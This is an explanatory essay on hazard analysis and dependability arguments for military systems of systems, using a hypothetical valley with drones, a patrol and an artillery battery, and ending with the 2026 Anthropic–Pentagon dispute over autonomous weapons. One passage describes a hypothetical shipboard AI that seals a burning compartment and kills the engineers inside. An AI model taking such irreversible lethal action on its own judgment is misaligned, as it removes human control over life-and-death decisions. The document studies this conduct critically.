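In *Developing a methodology to support the evolution of system of systems*, Lock adapts guide words for people who run systems but aren't safety specialists. The method helps them collect and discuss what they know about a planned change, then analyse its risks with a modified HAZOP. Lock tried it on the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The case suits a method about gradual change because the official review traced the danger to modifications made over about two decades. Lock concludes that the method would give valuable support. However, anyone who analyses a famous accident already knows which questions matter, so the case is stronger evidence that the method can express the Nimrod's problems than that users would have found them in advance.

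*Modelling and analysis of socio-technical system of systems* (Lock and Sommerville, 2010) describes a method that starts from capabilities, meaning what a system can do for others. Users draw the capabilities and their dependencies, then look for hazards and work out what would happen if something changed. In a drawing of the valley, the capability "confirm a launcher's position" would depend on both drones, and each drone's own position would depend on satellite signals. This shared dependency is easier to notice in a drawing than in two specifications.

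### Asking how a command could be unsafe

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* treats safety as a control problem, as the analyses of the Black Hawk and Tornado losses did. A controller (a person, program or organisation) gives commands and receives reports, and acts on a "process model" of whatever it controls. Accidents happen when that model is wrong, when a command doesn't take effect, or when several controllers fail to coordinate.

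Engineers can apply the same idea before an accident, using System-Theoretic Process Analysis. They draw a diagram of who controls what, then ask how each command could be unsafe: if nobody gives it, if someone gives it in the wrong circumstances, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts too long. Here is the result for the brigade's clearance to fire.

| How the clearance could be unsafe | Example | What would be wrong in the software's picture |
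|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A launcher fires on a village while the software refuses the shot | An old report puts the patrol close to the target |
| Given when it shouldn't be | The patrol is beside the launcher | The map shows the patrol 800 metres away |
| Given too late | The launcher has gone and a bus has stopped in its place | The last video is several minutes old |
| Lasts too long | A drone looks away before the gun fires | The software still lists the target as observed |

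The danger in the last row could arise even if every device met its specification, so a search for broken components would probably miss it. The table also lists a refusal as potentially unsafe, which an analyst concerned only with wrong shots might overlook.

Kobetski, of a Swedish research institute, helped extend Leveson's approach to systems of systems and to risks other than those to safety. The extended approach aims to derive requirements for individual members that reduce the risk to the whole. The case study was platooning, in which vehicles follow one another closely under partly automatic control. Analysts still have to draw the control arrangement correctly. In the valley, the ally's government also controls the battery, and a British analyst's diagram would be misleading if it left that government out.

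Rae and Alexander (2011), in *Is the "System of Systems" a Useful Concept for Hazard Analysis?*, note that engineers have no universally agreed definition of a hazard and no deterministic method for finding all of a system's hazards. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly give an example from medicine, in which two safety specialists and a doctor brainstormed about imaginary artificial platelets that would help blood to clot. They listed eight kinds of accident and seven hazards. One of the accidents was widespread clotting throughout the body, which is usually fatal. None of the seven hazards could lead to it, so they knew that at least one hazard was missing.

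### Simulating the whole network

People analysing hazards in a meeting can follow one deviation at a time, but they struggle when several occur together. Alexander and Kelly developed a way to simulate these combinations on a computer. Alexander described it in a 2007 doctoral thesis, and the two published a journal article on it in 2013.

Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly describe a method that uses multi-agent simulation, in which a separate program represents each member of the network, with its own goals, information and behaviour. Engineers begin with an existing description of the network, such as one in MODAF, the Ministry of Defence's format. They choose the accidents that concern them and the situations the network should handle. To find deviations, they apply five guide words to each of six parts of a generic agent, which produces up to 30 questions about every member. Then they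 run the simulation with different combinations of deviations and record what happens.

The number of combinations of deviations soon becomes unmanageable. If analysts kept five deviations for each of the valley's six members, each of the 30 could be present or absent, giving more than a billion combinations. Analysts using the York method assign each deviation a probability and skip any combination with a probability below one in ten million per year of operation, a threshold taken from the nuclear industry.

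For the valley, suppose each deviation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in an operation, and the brigade ignores anything rarer than one in ten million per operation. The chance of a particular pair of deviations is about one in a million, and that of a particular trio is about one in a billion. The computer therefore needs only 466 runs for each situation: one with no deviations, 30 with one and 435 with two.

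Leaving out simulation runs because their combination of deviations is improbable is justified only if the deviations are independent. Multiplying three small probabilities would exclude the run in which one jammer blocks the satellite signals of both drones and the position reporter. Analysts need to enter the jammer as a single deviation with three effects, which they can do only if they have already noticed the shared dependency.

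The runs produce far more data than anyone can read. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006), in *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning*, used a simulated military network to explore whether machine learning could pick out possible causes of accidents. The York method uses decision trees, which turn the results into readable rules, such as one linking an aircraft's loss of radio to a collision with another aircraft. A separate tool traces a single accident back through the events that led to it. It might show that a drone received the location of an enemy unit, adopted the goal of destroying it, chose an air strike and dropped a bomb.

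The researchers tried the method on a hypothetical case and on one from industry, and reported finding "some interesting hazards". They called the results promising and wanted others to repeat the work in a real development project. They sensibly considered the method worth using if it finds one real hazard that other methods missed, even if some of its other findings are unrealistic. In practice, the time engineers spend on false hazards limits how many are acceptable.

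A simulation without accidents is much harder to interpret. The runs may not have uncovered every hazard in the model, and the model may lack hazards that exist in reality. For example, a simulated position reporter would send an old position with the current time only if a programmer had included that behaviour. If the programmer assumed that the device stops transmitting when it loses the satellite signal, the simulation could run the valley scenario a million times without reproducing the accident. Adding realistic detail doesn't solve this problem, because engineers may not know about a software fault in the real device.

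Alexander, Herbert and Kelly (2009), in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, warn that attractive animations can convince people to trust a bad model, and borrow the phrase "Garbage In, Hollywood Out" to describe this. They also warn technical staff against assuming that they can identify the members of a system, work out the properties of each, combine them and "see what will emerge". Engineers using the tracing tool may stop looking for other explanations of an accident once they have a plausible one.

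Alexander's later work includes simulations of drone collision avoidance and robot swarm control in which a search algorithm changes the conditions to provoke failures. This search imitates a hostile opponent better than random sampling does, but it can still try only the changes its programmers have provided for.

### Interface contracts for British Army equipment

Simulation is easier if each owner states what its system will do for the others. Payne and colleagues used interface contracts to do this in a study with the Ministry of Defence. The study supported Land Open Systems Architecture, the ministry's attempt to make army equipment work together. They said in a presentation that a soldier on foot might encounter 24 types of battery and that operations rooms were not integrated.

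The researchers' example had four members: a soldier in a vehicle's crew, a soldier on foot, the vehicle and a patrol officer. Each contract left the owner free to choose how to comply. The contracts originally covered only data, so the researchers extended them to electrical power. They then asked how the group would behave if a high-bandwidth link was unavailable, a message was lost or the power supply fell below 9 volts, and whether they could tell safe states from unsafe ones.

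The most concrete result came from co-simulation, which joins a model of software, which changes in steps, to a model of physical equipment, which changes continuously. In the simulation, two soldiers drew power from one vehicle. One soldier's scanning equipment used between 0 and 250 watts, depending on its task, and the positioning equipment switched between 50 and 175 watts. The battery charger used 300 watts, and its software was supposed to let it run only when the other equipment was using less than 200 watts. But that equipment could start drawing more power while the battery was charging, and the charger took time to react, so the soldier's total demand briefly jumped to 600 watts.

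No component had failed, and a designer who looked only at the charging rule might have thought it safe. Payne and colleagues suggest that designers could forecast demand, check it more often or spread control among several devices. The discovery was useful because it came before anyone had built the equipment.

The same approach can reveal a gap in the valley's requirements. These contracts cover a clearance to fire while Drone B watches the target.

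| Member | Guarantees | Assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Position reporter | Every report carries the time of the last satellite fix | The patrol keeps the device switched on |
| Tracking service | The circle around the patrol grows with the age of the fix | Every report carries the time of the fix |
| Drone B | It gives a warning before it leaves a target under clearance | **Someone tells it which targets are under clearance** |
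| Command post | It withdraws the clearance when it receives the warning | The battery accepts a cancellation until it fires |
| Battery | It accepts a cancellation until it fires | Cancellations come only from the command post |

Drone B can't give the warning unless it receives notice of the clearance, and no other member's contract guarantees that notice. The brigade should add this guarantee to the command post's contract. A reviewer can find the gap without running any software, by trying to match every assumption with a guarantee.

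Engineers can also translate contracts into a mathematical model and run a model checker, a program that examines every state the model can reach and looks for forbidden ones. Staging the valley's 4,096 joint states in the field would take months, but a computer can handle them and the many more that timing adds. The forbidden state might be "the clearance is valid and nobody is watching the target". If the checker found that this state could be reached, the brigade would have an exact sequence of events to prevent.

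Payne and colleagues simulated a mathematical model of their example and reviewed the diagrams informally, but did no model checking or theorem proving. Their tools were at different stages of maturity. The study supports their conclusion that such a method is feasible, but it doesn't show that any army network meets its contracts. Model checking couldn't show that either unless someone also tested whether the real equipment behaved as the model did.

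### Assessing risk during operation

No analysis done before use can cover every combination, so some researchers have proposed continuing the analysis while the network runs. Aitken, Alexander and Kelly argued for this in *A case for dynamic risk assessment in NEC systems of systems* (2010). In *A risk modelling approach for a Communicating System of Systems* (2011), they built a risk model from a network's MODAF description. The University of York's *Establishing a Risk Modelling Approach for Communicating SoS* (2011) describes the tool they were developing, which was meant to show an operator in the field a live picture of safety concerns and let the operator compare configurations. A second University of York report on the same unfinished prototype adds that users could weigh risk against resource use. In the valley, an officer might see how much riskier the next shot would become if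 Drone B went back to its airfield.

Such a tool needs estimates of how one event affects another. *A model-based approach to system of systems risk management* (Kinder, Henshaw and Simieniuch, 2015) proposes a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that links causes and effects by probabilities. It would use the results of many randomised simulation runs, so that it relies less on people's guesses. Axelsson similarly suggests adding data collected over time to an initial risk analysis, so that owners can use experience to reduce risk as the network changes.

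Work on jet engines shows why fixed limits may not be enough. In *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues consider a controller that normally keeps an engine 6.6% away from surge, a disturbance of the airflow that can destroy it. If the aircraft needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision, a margin of 1% might be safer overall. The controller would therefore have to assess the risks and change its limits in flight. But a faulty or slow sensor could make it misjudge the risks, and an inaccurate model of the engine could introduce new dangers. The controller would also have to predict what happens next, or its plan might be out of date before it could act.

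*Computational Intelligence for Safety Assurance of Cooperative Systems of Systems* (Kabir and Papadopoulos, 2020) develops this idea for systems with different owners. Each system carries a software agent with a model of its own faults. The agents monitor their systems, exchange information and together judge whether the current combination is safe. The paper's example is three factory robots that have to drill a hole, insert a screw and tighten it. Each robot can do one job at a time and can change tools. The assessment has three possible results: carry on, rearrange the robots, or stop because no arrangement would work. If Robots 1 and 3 can only tighten screws, for example, the system must stop.

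The model gave the expected answer in the six invented scenarios that the paper reports. Each robot has eight possible sets of working tools, so there are 512 combinations, of which 247 let the robots finish the job in some arrangement. Engineers could list all the combinations in advance, so the scenarios are an easy test and don't test the method's main claim, that it can handle configurations nobody can list.

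The robots also had one agreed purpose and reported their faults accurately. In the valley, the owners disagree about what counts as a failure, and the faulty position reporter would show that it was working normally. A live risk display that relied on such reports could show a low risk just before the battery fired on the patrol. The tool needs some independent check, such as comparing the patrol's reported position with people visible on the drone video.

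### What each method would miss in the valley

The methods find different faults, so the brigade should choose them according to what it is worried about.

| Method | A fault it would probably find | A fault it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Long test of the clearance software alone | It often mistakes farm lorries for launchers | The map gives it a wrong patrol position |
| Joint test of the network | Both drones fly to the same half of the valley | The enemy invents a new decoy afterwards |
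| Guide words | A position report arrives late | Several normal actions coincide and cause harm |
| Control-based analysis | Nobody has the duty to withdraw a clearance | A programming mistake makes one shot in 5,000 go wrong |
| Simulation | Two known deviations combine badly | A device fails in a way the programmers didn't include |
| Interface contracts | One owner relies on something nobody has promised | Two drones collide, although no contract connects them |
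| Risk assessment during operation | A drone reports a failing camera | A device reports that it is healthy but sends wrong positions |

The owners can also estimate how many hazards they have missed, with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams analyse the valley separately. The first finds 20 hazards, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so its 15 are probably about half of all the hazards, which suggests a total of 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain.

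This estimate assumes that the teams overlook hazards independently. If they had the same training, they would probably overlook the same ones, so their findings would overlap more and the estimate would be too low. The brigade could reduce this problem by giving one team guide words and the other a control diagram, and by including someone from the patrol who knows that the satellite signal disappears in the gorge.

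## How a dependability argument justifies delegating a decision

After this analysis, the owners will probably still have missed a few hazards, and they will have run too few trials to rule out rare errors. The brigade's risk owner must still decide whether software may re-task the drones or clear the battery to fire. A dependability argument sets out the reasons for such a decision, so that anyone who disagrees can point to the step they dispute.

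### Goal Structuring Notation

Despotou and Kelly used Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram with five main elements. The examples below come from an argument for letting software re-task the drones.

| Element | Shape | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim that is either true or false | The software is dependable enough to direct the drones |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How smaller goals add up to a larger one | Consider each hazard that the analysts found |
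| Solution | Circle | Evidence | Results of a joint exercise |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The conditions in which a goal applies | Two drones, one patrol, daylight |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | Something the authors accept without proof | The patrol keeps its position reporter switched on |

Whether an argument still applies often depends on its context. If the regiment sends a third drone, the argument no longer applies because it covered only two, even though nothing in the diagram has been disproved. The notation also doesn't show whether the reasoning is good. An engineer can draw an arrow from a goal about false positions to a test in which every position was correct, and the diagram will still look complete.

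### Joining arguments from separate owners

The squadron holds the evidence about Drone B and the ally holds the evidence about the guns, so no single author could write the whole argument for the valley. In modular GSN, each owner writes a separate argument, called a module, and publishes the goals that others may rely on. Engineers then write a contract that records which goal in one module supports which goal in another. This contract covers what other owners may conclude from the evidence, whereas an interface contract covers what a system will do.

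Suppose the contractor's argument depends on the goal "every position report carries the time of the last satellite fix". The battalion's argument supports only the weaker claim that the device attaches that time to 999 reports in 1,000 at temperatures above −10°C. The contractor can handle the missing times by rejecting any report without one. For colder nights, either the battalion must retest the device or the brigade must stop relying on it.

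Two owners' arguments can also be circular, with each relying on the other. The battalion might argue that an occasional false position does no harm because the tracking service filters it out, while the contractor argues that the service needs no filter because the device is reliable. Each argument looks sound alone, but if both are accepted, nothing stops the false position. Reviewers can find such circles by tracing the contracts from module to module. They should also list every module's assumptions together. If "satellite signals are available" appears three times, they have found a common-cause failure that none of the three authors could see.

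The owners of the joined argument can still keep parts of it secret. The squadron might publish a goal about Drone B but withhold the evidence. The brigade would then have to trust the squadron, or the two would have to agree on an assessor who could read the evidence.

### SACE, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a safety case for a system that makes its own decisions. The University of York first issued it in 2022, and version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises the last of its eight stages. Engineers produce an argument at each stage and repeat earlier stages when later ones reveal something new.

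| Stage | What engineers do | What the resulting argument claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Define the system's autonomous tasks, its operational design domain and the scenarios within it | The definition completely and correctly covers where the system can work safely |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Analyse the system's decisions and its interactions with its surroundings | The engineers have identified all hazardous scenarios |
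| 3. Safe operating concept | Write safety requirements for the whole system | A system that meets them sufficiently reduces the risk of every hazardous scenario |
| 4. Safety requirements | Divide those requirements among subsystems and components | Each level preserves the intent of the level above |
| 5. Design | Choose a design and have someone independent review it | The design can meet the requirements |
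| 6. Hazardous failures | Look for harm that the chosen design could cause | The engineers have found and acceptably managed such failures |
| 7. Operation out of context | Plan for leaving the operational design domain | The system knows when it is leaving, and stays sufficiently safe outside and while crossing |
| 8. Verification | Test, simulate or mathematically prove | The evidence shows that the system meets each requirement |

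Detail matters in the first stage. An office robot's designers might list "walls" as part of its surroundings and forget that its laser sensor can't detect translucent ones. For the valley, "cloud" would be too vague, because how much the drones' cameras can see depends on how low the cloud is.

In the second stage, engineers list the actual situation, the system's information about it and the system's options for each decision. For example, Drone B has gone home, but the re-tasking software still lists it as watching the patrol. The software could leave Drone A where it is or send it north, and sending it north would leave the patrol unobserved. Engineers record the situation and the harmful decision but omit the incorrect information, because it is only one possible cause. They then have to guard against the decision whatever causes it.

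The third stage may produce a "reduced operating domain" for use when something fails. For instance, a driverless shuttle that loses its long-range sensors could continue at low speed. If one drone's camera failed, the re-tasking software might keep control of the other drone only in the half of the valley where the patrol was.

Engineers repeat the fourth, fifth and sixth stages at each level of the design. Hawkins and colleagues want them to consider backup components that differ from each other, ways to recover from known faults, and an independent monitor that checks the system's behaviour during use. They also add guide words for autonomous systems, one of which, "erroneous but credible", describes the patrol's false position.

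The seventh stage defines four states, depending on whether the system is inside or outside its domain and whether it is acting autonomously. Acting autonomously outside the domain is the most dangerous state, and a system should never switch autonomy on while outside it. Sensors are slow and imprecise, so the system needs a safety margin. For example, a drone that can fly safely in winds of 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its limit. Engineers must also choose what the system does if it ends up outside the domain anyway, such as returning, entering a basic safe mode or handing control to a person.

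The eighth stage involves reporting the results and justifying the mix of tests, simulation and proof. Hawkins and colleagues recommend combining proofs with tests because a mathematical model may leave something out.

Black squares on the SACE diagrams, called "assurance claim points", mark places where readers need a separate reason for confidence. For example, a list of hazards might support the goal "we have dealt with every hazard", and the square refers readers to an argument about whether the list is complete. This is an improvement on presenting the list without that argument.

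The guidance covers individual systems, not groups of autonomous systems that work together, so the brigade in the valley would still need contracts between modules. It also takes as given the definition of "sufficiently safe" and the legal and ethical judgements behind it. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the stages with short examples and leave fuller case studies for later, so the support for SACE comes from reasoning, and nobody has yet measured its effect on accidents.

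### "Safe to operate itself safely"

The Royal Navy divides safety between equipment and people. Engineers certify that equipment is "safe to operate", while trainers and commanding officers make sure that people "operate safely". Senior people called duty holders accept the remaining risks to life, with the most senior accepting the gravest. In *Operating itself safely*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues (2025) explain the division using a handgun. The gun has certificates for its design and maintenance, and the soldier has training in when to pull the trigger. If software inside the weapon makes that decision, neither the engineers nor the trainers have a suitable way to certify it.

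*Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, a paper by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues for a 2024 naval engineering conference, proposes a third certificate, "safe to operate itself safely". The paper describes a hypothetical AI that runs a ship's machinery and detects a fire beside a leaking fuel valve. The AI seals the compartment and removes the oxygen, which saves the ship but kills the engineers inside. A human chief engineer might or might not have done the same, and someone might have to justify the AI's choice in court.

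Under the proposal, an organisation would prepare its rules before buying anything, map the surrounding system of systems and assess the risks. It would then answer go/no-go questions, including whether the task needs autonomy. A system that passed would receive interim accreditation for a specific environment. It could earn full accreditation through a long record of safe use, and the authorities could withdraw either accreditation at any time. This gradual process suits re-tasking, where the brigade can learn from small mistakes, but it suits fire clearance poorly because the record of operational use would consist of real shots.

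So far, the framework has been checked only against expert opinion. The researchers were still interviewing duty holders, commanders, designers and others when they wrote the conference paper. Cranfield University's page about the doctoral project, *Safe to operate itself safely*, reports that the team refined the framework using 20 interviews. Workshops to test it were under way, with final refinement and publication still to come. The project was due to end in June 2026. Because the interviews helped shape the framework, they can't also serve as an independent test of it, and the team has not reported using it to accredit a weapon.

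In their early conclusions, Spayne and colleagues reported that most interviewees confused automation with autonomy. They judged that buying systems that normally operate autonomously was not viable, and preferred autonomy as an emergency backup, for instance when an operator is incapacitated.

### Two arguments for the valley

The brigade could support each delegation in four ways. The figures here and below are invented.

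| Support | Re-tasking the drones | Clearing the battery to fire |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good as the person | Launchers and the patrol go unobserved for no longer than under officers | Each important type of wrong clearance is no more common than under officers |
| Limits on authority | Drones stay in the valley, never leave the patrol unobserved for more than five minutes, and never leave a target under clearance | No shots within 500 metres of a friendly circle, and no more than three clearances before an officer renews the authority |
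| A person can intervene in time | An officer can reverse a poor order within two minutes | An officer can stop a wrong shot before the gun fires |
| Safe behaviour when links fail | Drones orbit for five minutes, climb and fly home by a fixed route | The clearance lapses and the gun doesn't fire |

**Performance.** Before the brigade can claim that software is as good as a person, it has to decide which person to compare it with. Hawkins and colleagues describe a British consultation on self-driving cars that offered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who doesn't cause accidents through their own fault, and something safer than the average driver. None won a majority. The brigade might have to choose between a rested officer and an exhausted one. The fairest comparison is with the best alternative available to the brigade, which may be an officer advised by the software.

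Suppose officers and software judge the same 1,000 staged situations, with a real patrol on the radio. Both are wrong in 4 situations, only the officers in 16, and only the software in 6, so the officers make 20 errors and the software 10. If they were equally good, there would be only about a 2.6% chance of the software doing at least this well in the 22 situations where exactly one of them was wrong. The software is therefore probably better on average. But if the six errors that only the software made all involved false patrol positions, which the officers caught by calling the patrol, delegating the decision to the software would make the patrol less safe.

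Software with a lower error rate can also make more errors if it clears more shots. If officers clear 20 shots a day and 1% are wrong, they make two wrong clearances every ten days. Software that clears 60 shots a day at an error rate of 0.5% makes three. It may still save lives by stopping more launchers, but the brigade has to make that argument openly, because the people those launchers threaten may not be the people the extra shells endanger.

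Ordinary code can enforce the re-tasking limits fairly easily by checking each order against a timer and a map of the valley, then blocking any order that breaks a rule. The same code can enforce the 500-metre rule for fire, but only around the position on the map. The cap of three clearances is valuable because it still works when the map is wrong. If a hidden flaw makes every clearance wrong, it can cause at most three bad shots before an officer has to look again.

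**Intervention.** A poor re-tasking order does its harm slowly, and an officer can usually undo it. With fire clearance, giving the officer more time to intervene also gives the launcher more time to leave. The table compares three ways of taking a shot, with times measured from the moment the launcher fires.

| Step | Officer decides, then the crew lays the gun | Officer decides while the crew lays the gun | Software clears, officer may veto |
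|---|---|---|---|
| Find the launcher | 40 s | 40 s | 40 s |
| Confirm it on video | 60 s | 60 s | 60 s |
| Decide and lay the gun | 130 s | 90 s | 50 s |
| Shell in flight | 35 s | 35 s | 35 s |
| **Total** | **265 s** | **225 s** | **185 s** |

If launcher crews leave after 240 seconds, the present procedure is too slow, but the brigade could solve the problem without delegating anything by letting the gun crew prepare while the officer decides. The naval go/no-go question should produce this kind of answer. If launcher crews learn to leave after 200 seconds, only the software is fast enough.

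The software's 50 seconds include 5 to decide and 45 for an officer to veto the shot. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that drivers who took over from an autonomous car needed about 35 seconds to steer it steadily. Vetoing a shot is a different task, so the figure doesn't apply directly, but it is a reason not to assume that 45 seconds is plenty. The brigade would have to repeat its test of human checking with a 45-second limit.

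**Lost links.** The clearance described in the table has a weakness. If the brigade withdraws it by sending a message, a jammer can block the message and the gun will fire. The brigade should therefore make the clearance expire unless the command post renews it every 10 seconds, so that a lost link prevents the shot.

This leaves the time the shell is in flight. A lorry travelling at 40 km/h covers about 110 metres in 10 seconds and nearly 400 more in the 35 seconds the shell is in the air. Even with perfect communications, the software has to predict whether anyone within about 500 metres will drive into the target. An officer has to make the same prediction, but may have local knowledge that the software lacks, such as that a school bus passes at four o'clock.

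The argument for fire clearance therefore needs several kinds of evidence that the argument for re-tasking can do without:

- Enough trials to bound each rare and deadly type of error. For re-tasking, weeks of ordinary use would reveal most of the mistakes that matter.
- Proof that the sources behind a clearance can fail separately, since a false map would mislead the software, the 500-metre rule and the officer together.
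- A measured rate at which officers veto wrong shots within 45 seconds.
- Predictions of where people will be when the shell lands, tested against real traffic.
- The ally's agreement to accept clearances from software and to let them expire.
- A legal review of the decision to fire.

The brigade could collect some of this evidence by having the software recommend shots while officers decide without seeing its recommendations. On these figures, a successful joint test would be enough to start re-tasking with interim approval, but not to delegate fire clearance in a valley with farms and a patrol. The brigade might be able to justify delegating fire clearance only in an area where it has confirmed that no friendly troops or civilians are present.

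### Speed, jamming and fatigue

The case for delegation is strongest when attacks arrive faster than people can answer them. If 12 launchers fire together and an officer spends 90 seconds on each, the officer makes the last decision after 18 minutes. Software that takes 5 seconds per launcher finishes all 12 in a minute. More officers would help, but a brigade can't add them during an attack.

One reply is that a person can decide earlier rather than faster. After checking that an area is clear, an officer could authorise fire on any launcher in it for the next ten minutes. The software would still choose the targets, but the officer would already have judged whether conditions made a mistake likely. This works best against a target such as a missile over open desert, where few other objects look similar and waiting is deadly, and is less convincing in a valley where lorries and launchers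 share a road.

The threat of jamming is another reason to delegate. If every shot needs an officer's approval, an enemy can stop the battery from firing by jamming its link to the officer. Software beside the guns would keep working. However, the same jammer may corrupt the satellite positions the software depends on. The brigade would then be delegating the decision in the conditions where its test results are the weakest evidence of how the software will behave. To answer this objection, the brigade would have to test the software under jamming and give it a source of positions that doesn't use satellites.

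Operators also get tired, unlike software, so a fair test should include officers at the end of a night shift. But fatigue is a reason to consider adding officers to the roster before introducing a new machine, and delegation doesn't remove the problem if the same officer must stay awake to veto shots.

### Unknown conditions, responsibility and law

The most serious objection to delegating the decision to fire is that nobody can list everything that might happen. Hawkins and colleagues accept that engineers will fail to foresee some scenarios in any complex domain, and so will have planned no protection against them. A person may notice that something is odd without having trained for that situation, as when a line of lorries turns out to be a wedding party.

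Both software and people can misread unfamiliar scenes, as the F-15 pilots did over Iraq. Software can also refuse to decide when a scene looks unfamiliar. These points only partly justify delegation, because the software may fail to recognise an unfamiliar scene, and an enemy could keep it refusing by making ordinary scenes look unfamiliar. They support delegation much better in a narrow, well-studied domain than in a busy one.

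A different objection concerns responsibility. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* lists accountability for algorithms and an "erosion of responsibility" among the challenges for policymakers. It also reports considerable public opposition to lethal autonomous systems in the UK and the US, though opposition falls when researchers describe a specific use and avoid framing it in terms of life or death. Supporters of delegation can answer that a named risk owner remains responsible for the limits, the tests and the decision to switch the software on. This answer works fairly well for foreseeable errors. It is weaker when the software does something nobody could have predicted from the evidence, because it would then be unfair to blame the risk owner, though worse to blame nobody.

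The people who accept a risk are also often not the people who bear it. Hawkins and colleagues point out that engineers judge the risk of a self-driving car on behalf of its passengers and other road users. In the valley, the brigade would judge on behalf of the patrol and the farmers, though it could at least ask the patrol.

The law of war imposes duties on human beings. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds the United Kingdom but not the United States, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify its targets. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage, and they must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive. Critics doubt that software can weigh harm against advantage, because the comparison has no fixed scale.

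A defender would say that the commander makes the legal judgement when authorising the software to act in a certain place, for a certain time and against a certain kind of target. This defence gets stronger as the time gets shorter and the place emptier, because less can change between the judgement and the shot. A month-long authorisation for the whole valley would leave the commander with little idea of what any particular attack would do.

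### Confirmation bias in safety cases

Even a careful argument can mislead the people who write it. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson, who developed the control-based hazard analysis described earlier, criticised safety cases mainly for encouraging confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe will notice and favour evidence of safety. Leveson preferred to ask them to show how it could be unsafe, which leads them to find different evidence and read the same results differently. She also complained that writers on safety cases mostly explained how to prepare them and seldom tested whether they worked.

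The Nimrod aircraft that burned over Afghanistan in 2006 had a safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 called "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would start from the dangers. The Nimrod case fits Leveson's explanation closely, though one example can't show that most safety cases fail.

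The usual defence is independent challenge. SACE requires an independent review of the design, and high-risk systems may need a reviewer from another organisation. The Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had failed in that role. Independence helps only if reviewers have enough time and knowledge, and the authority to refuse approval.

Authors can also record their doubts. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), advises that a team that finds no negative evidence has probably not "looked hard enough". A reviewer who finds only successful tests in an argument for the clearance software should therefore become more suspicious.

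Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed this into a stricter method, which they called Assurance 2.0 in a 2020 manifesto. Authors must actively search for "defeaters", meaning reasons why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. They either answer each defeater or record it as a remaining doubt and justify accepting it. Bloomfield and Rushby also want authors to ask how well evidence separates a claim from its opposite. One way to measure this is the ratio

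$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})}.$$

Suppose a brigade wants to test the claim that its clearance software catches false patrol positions. Three thousand trials in which every position was correct would be equally likely to come out clean whether the claim was true or false. The likelihood ratio is 1, so these trials provide no evidence for the claim. If the testers plant 20 false positions, software that catches 99% of false positions would catch all 20 about 82% of the time, while software that catches 80% would do so about 1.2% of the time. Catching all 20 would therefore favor the 99% rate over the 80% rate by a ratio of about 71, which is much stronger evidence than the 3,000 clean trials provide.

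These methods address Leveson's criticism in principle because they require the author to look for problems, but an author who wants approval can still record weak doubts that are easy to answer. The brigade could reduce this temptation by paying a separate team, with the same access to the evidence, to write the argument against delegation.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A public dispute in 2026 concerned a similar claim, but neither side published a dependability case. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

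Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* on 26 February that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and said they might prove critical to national defence. He also said Anthropic had offered to work with the Department of War on making AI systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

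The department's replies were mostly about authority. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told Anthropic its concerns were "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" and accused him of wanting to control the military, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Todd Blanche of the Justice Department later wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.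 The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

These statements don't directly contradict each other, because Anthropic made a claim about reliability and the government made a claim about who decides. Amodei's claim may well be right, but his statement includes no error rates, no operational design domain and no comparison with soldiers, so a reader can't tell how unreliable the models are or for which weapons. The government didn't answer with evidence that the models were reliable enough. A proper argument would need knowledge from both sides, because the company understands how its model fails and the department understands the operation. Anthropic also couldn't enforce its limits, because they existed only in the contract and the company couldn't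 directly see how the department used the model.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws. On 27 August the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

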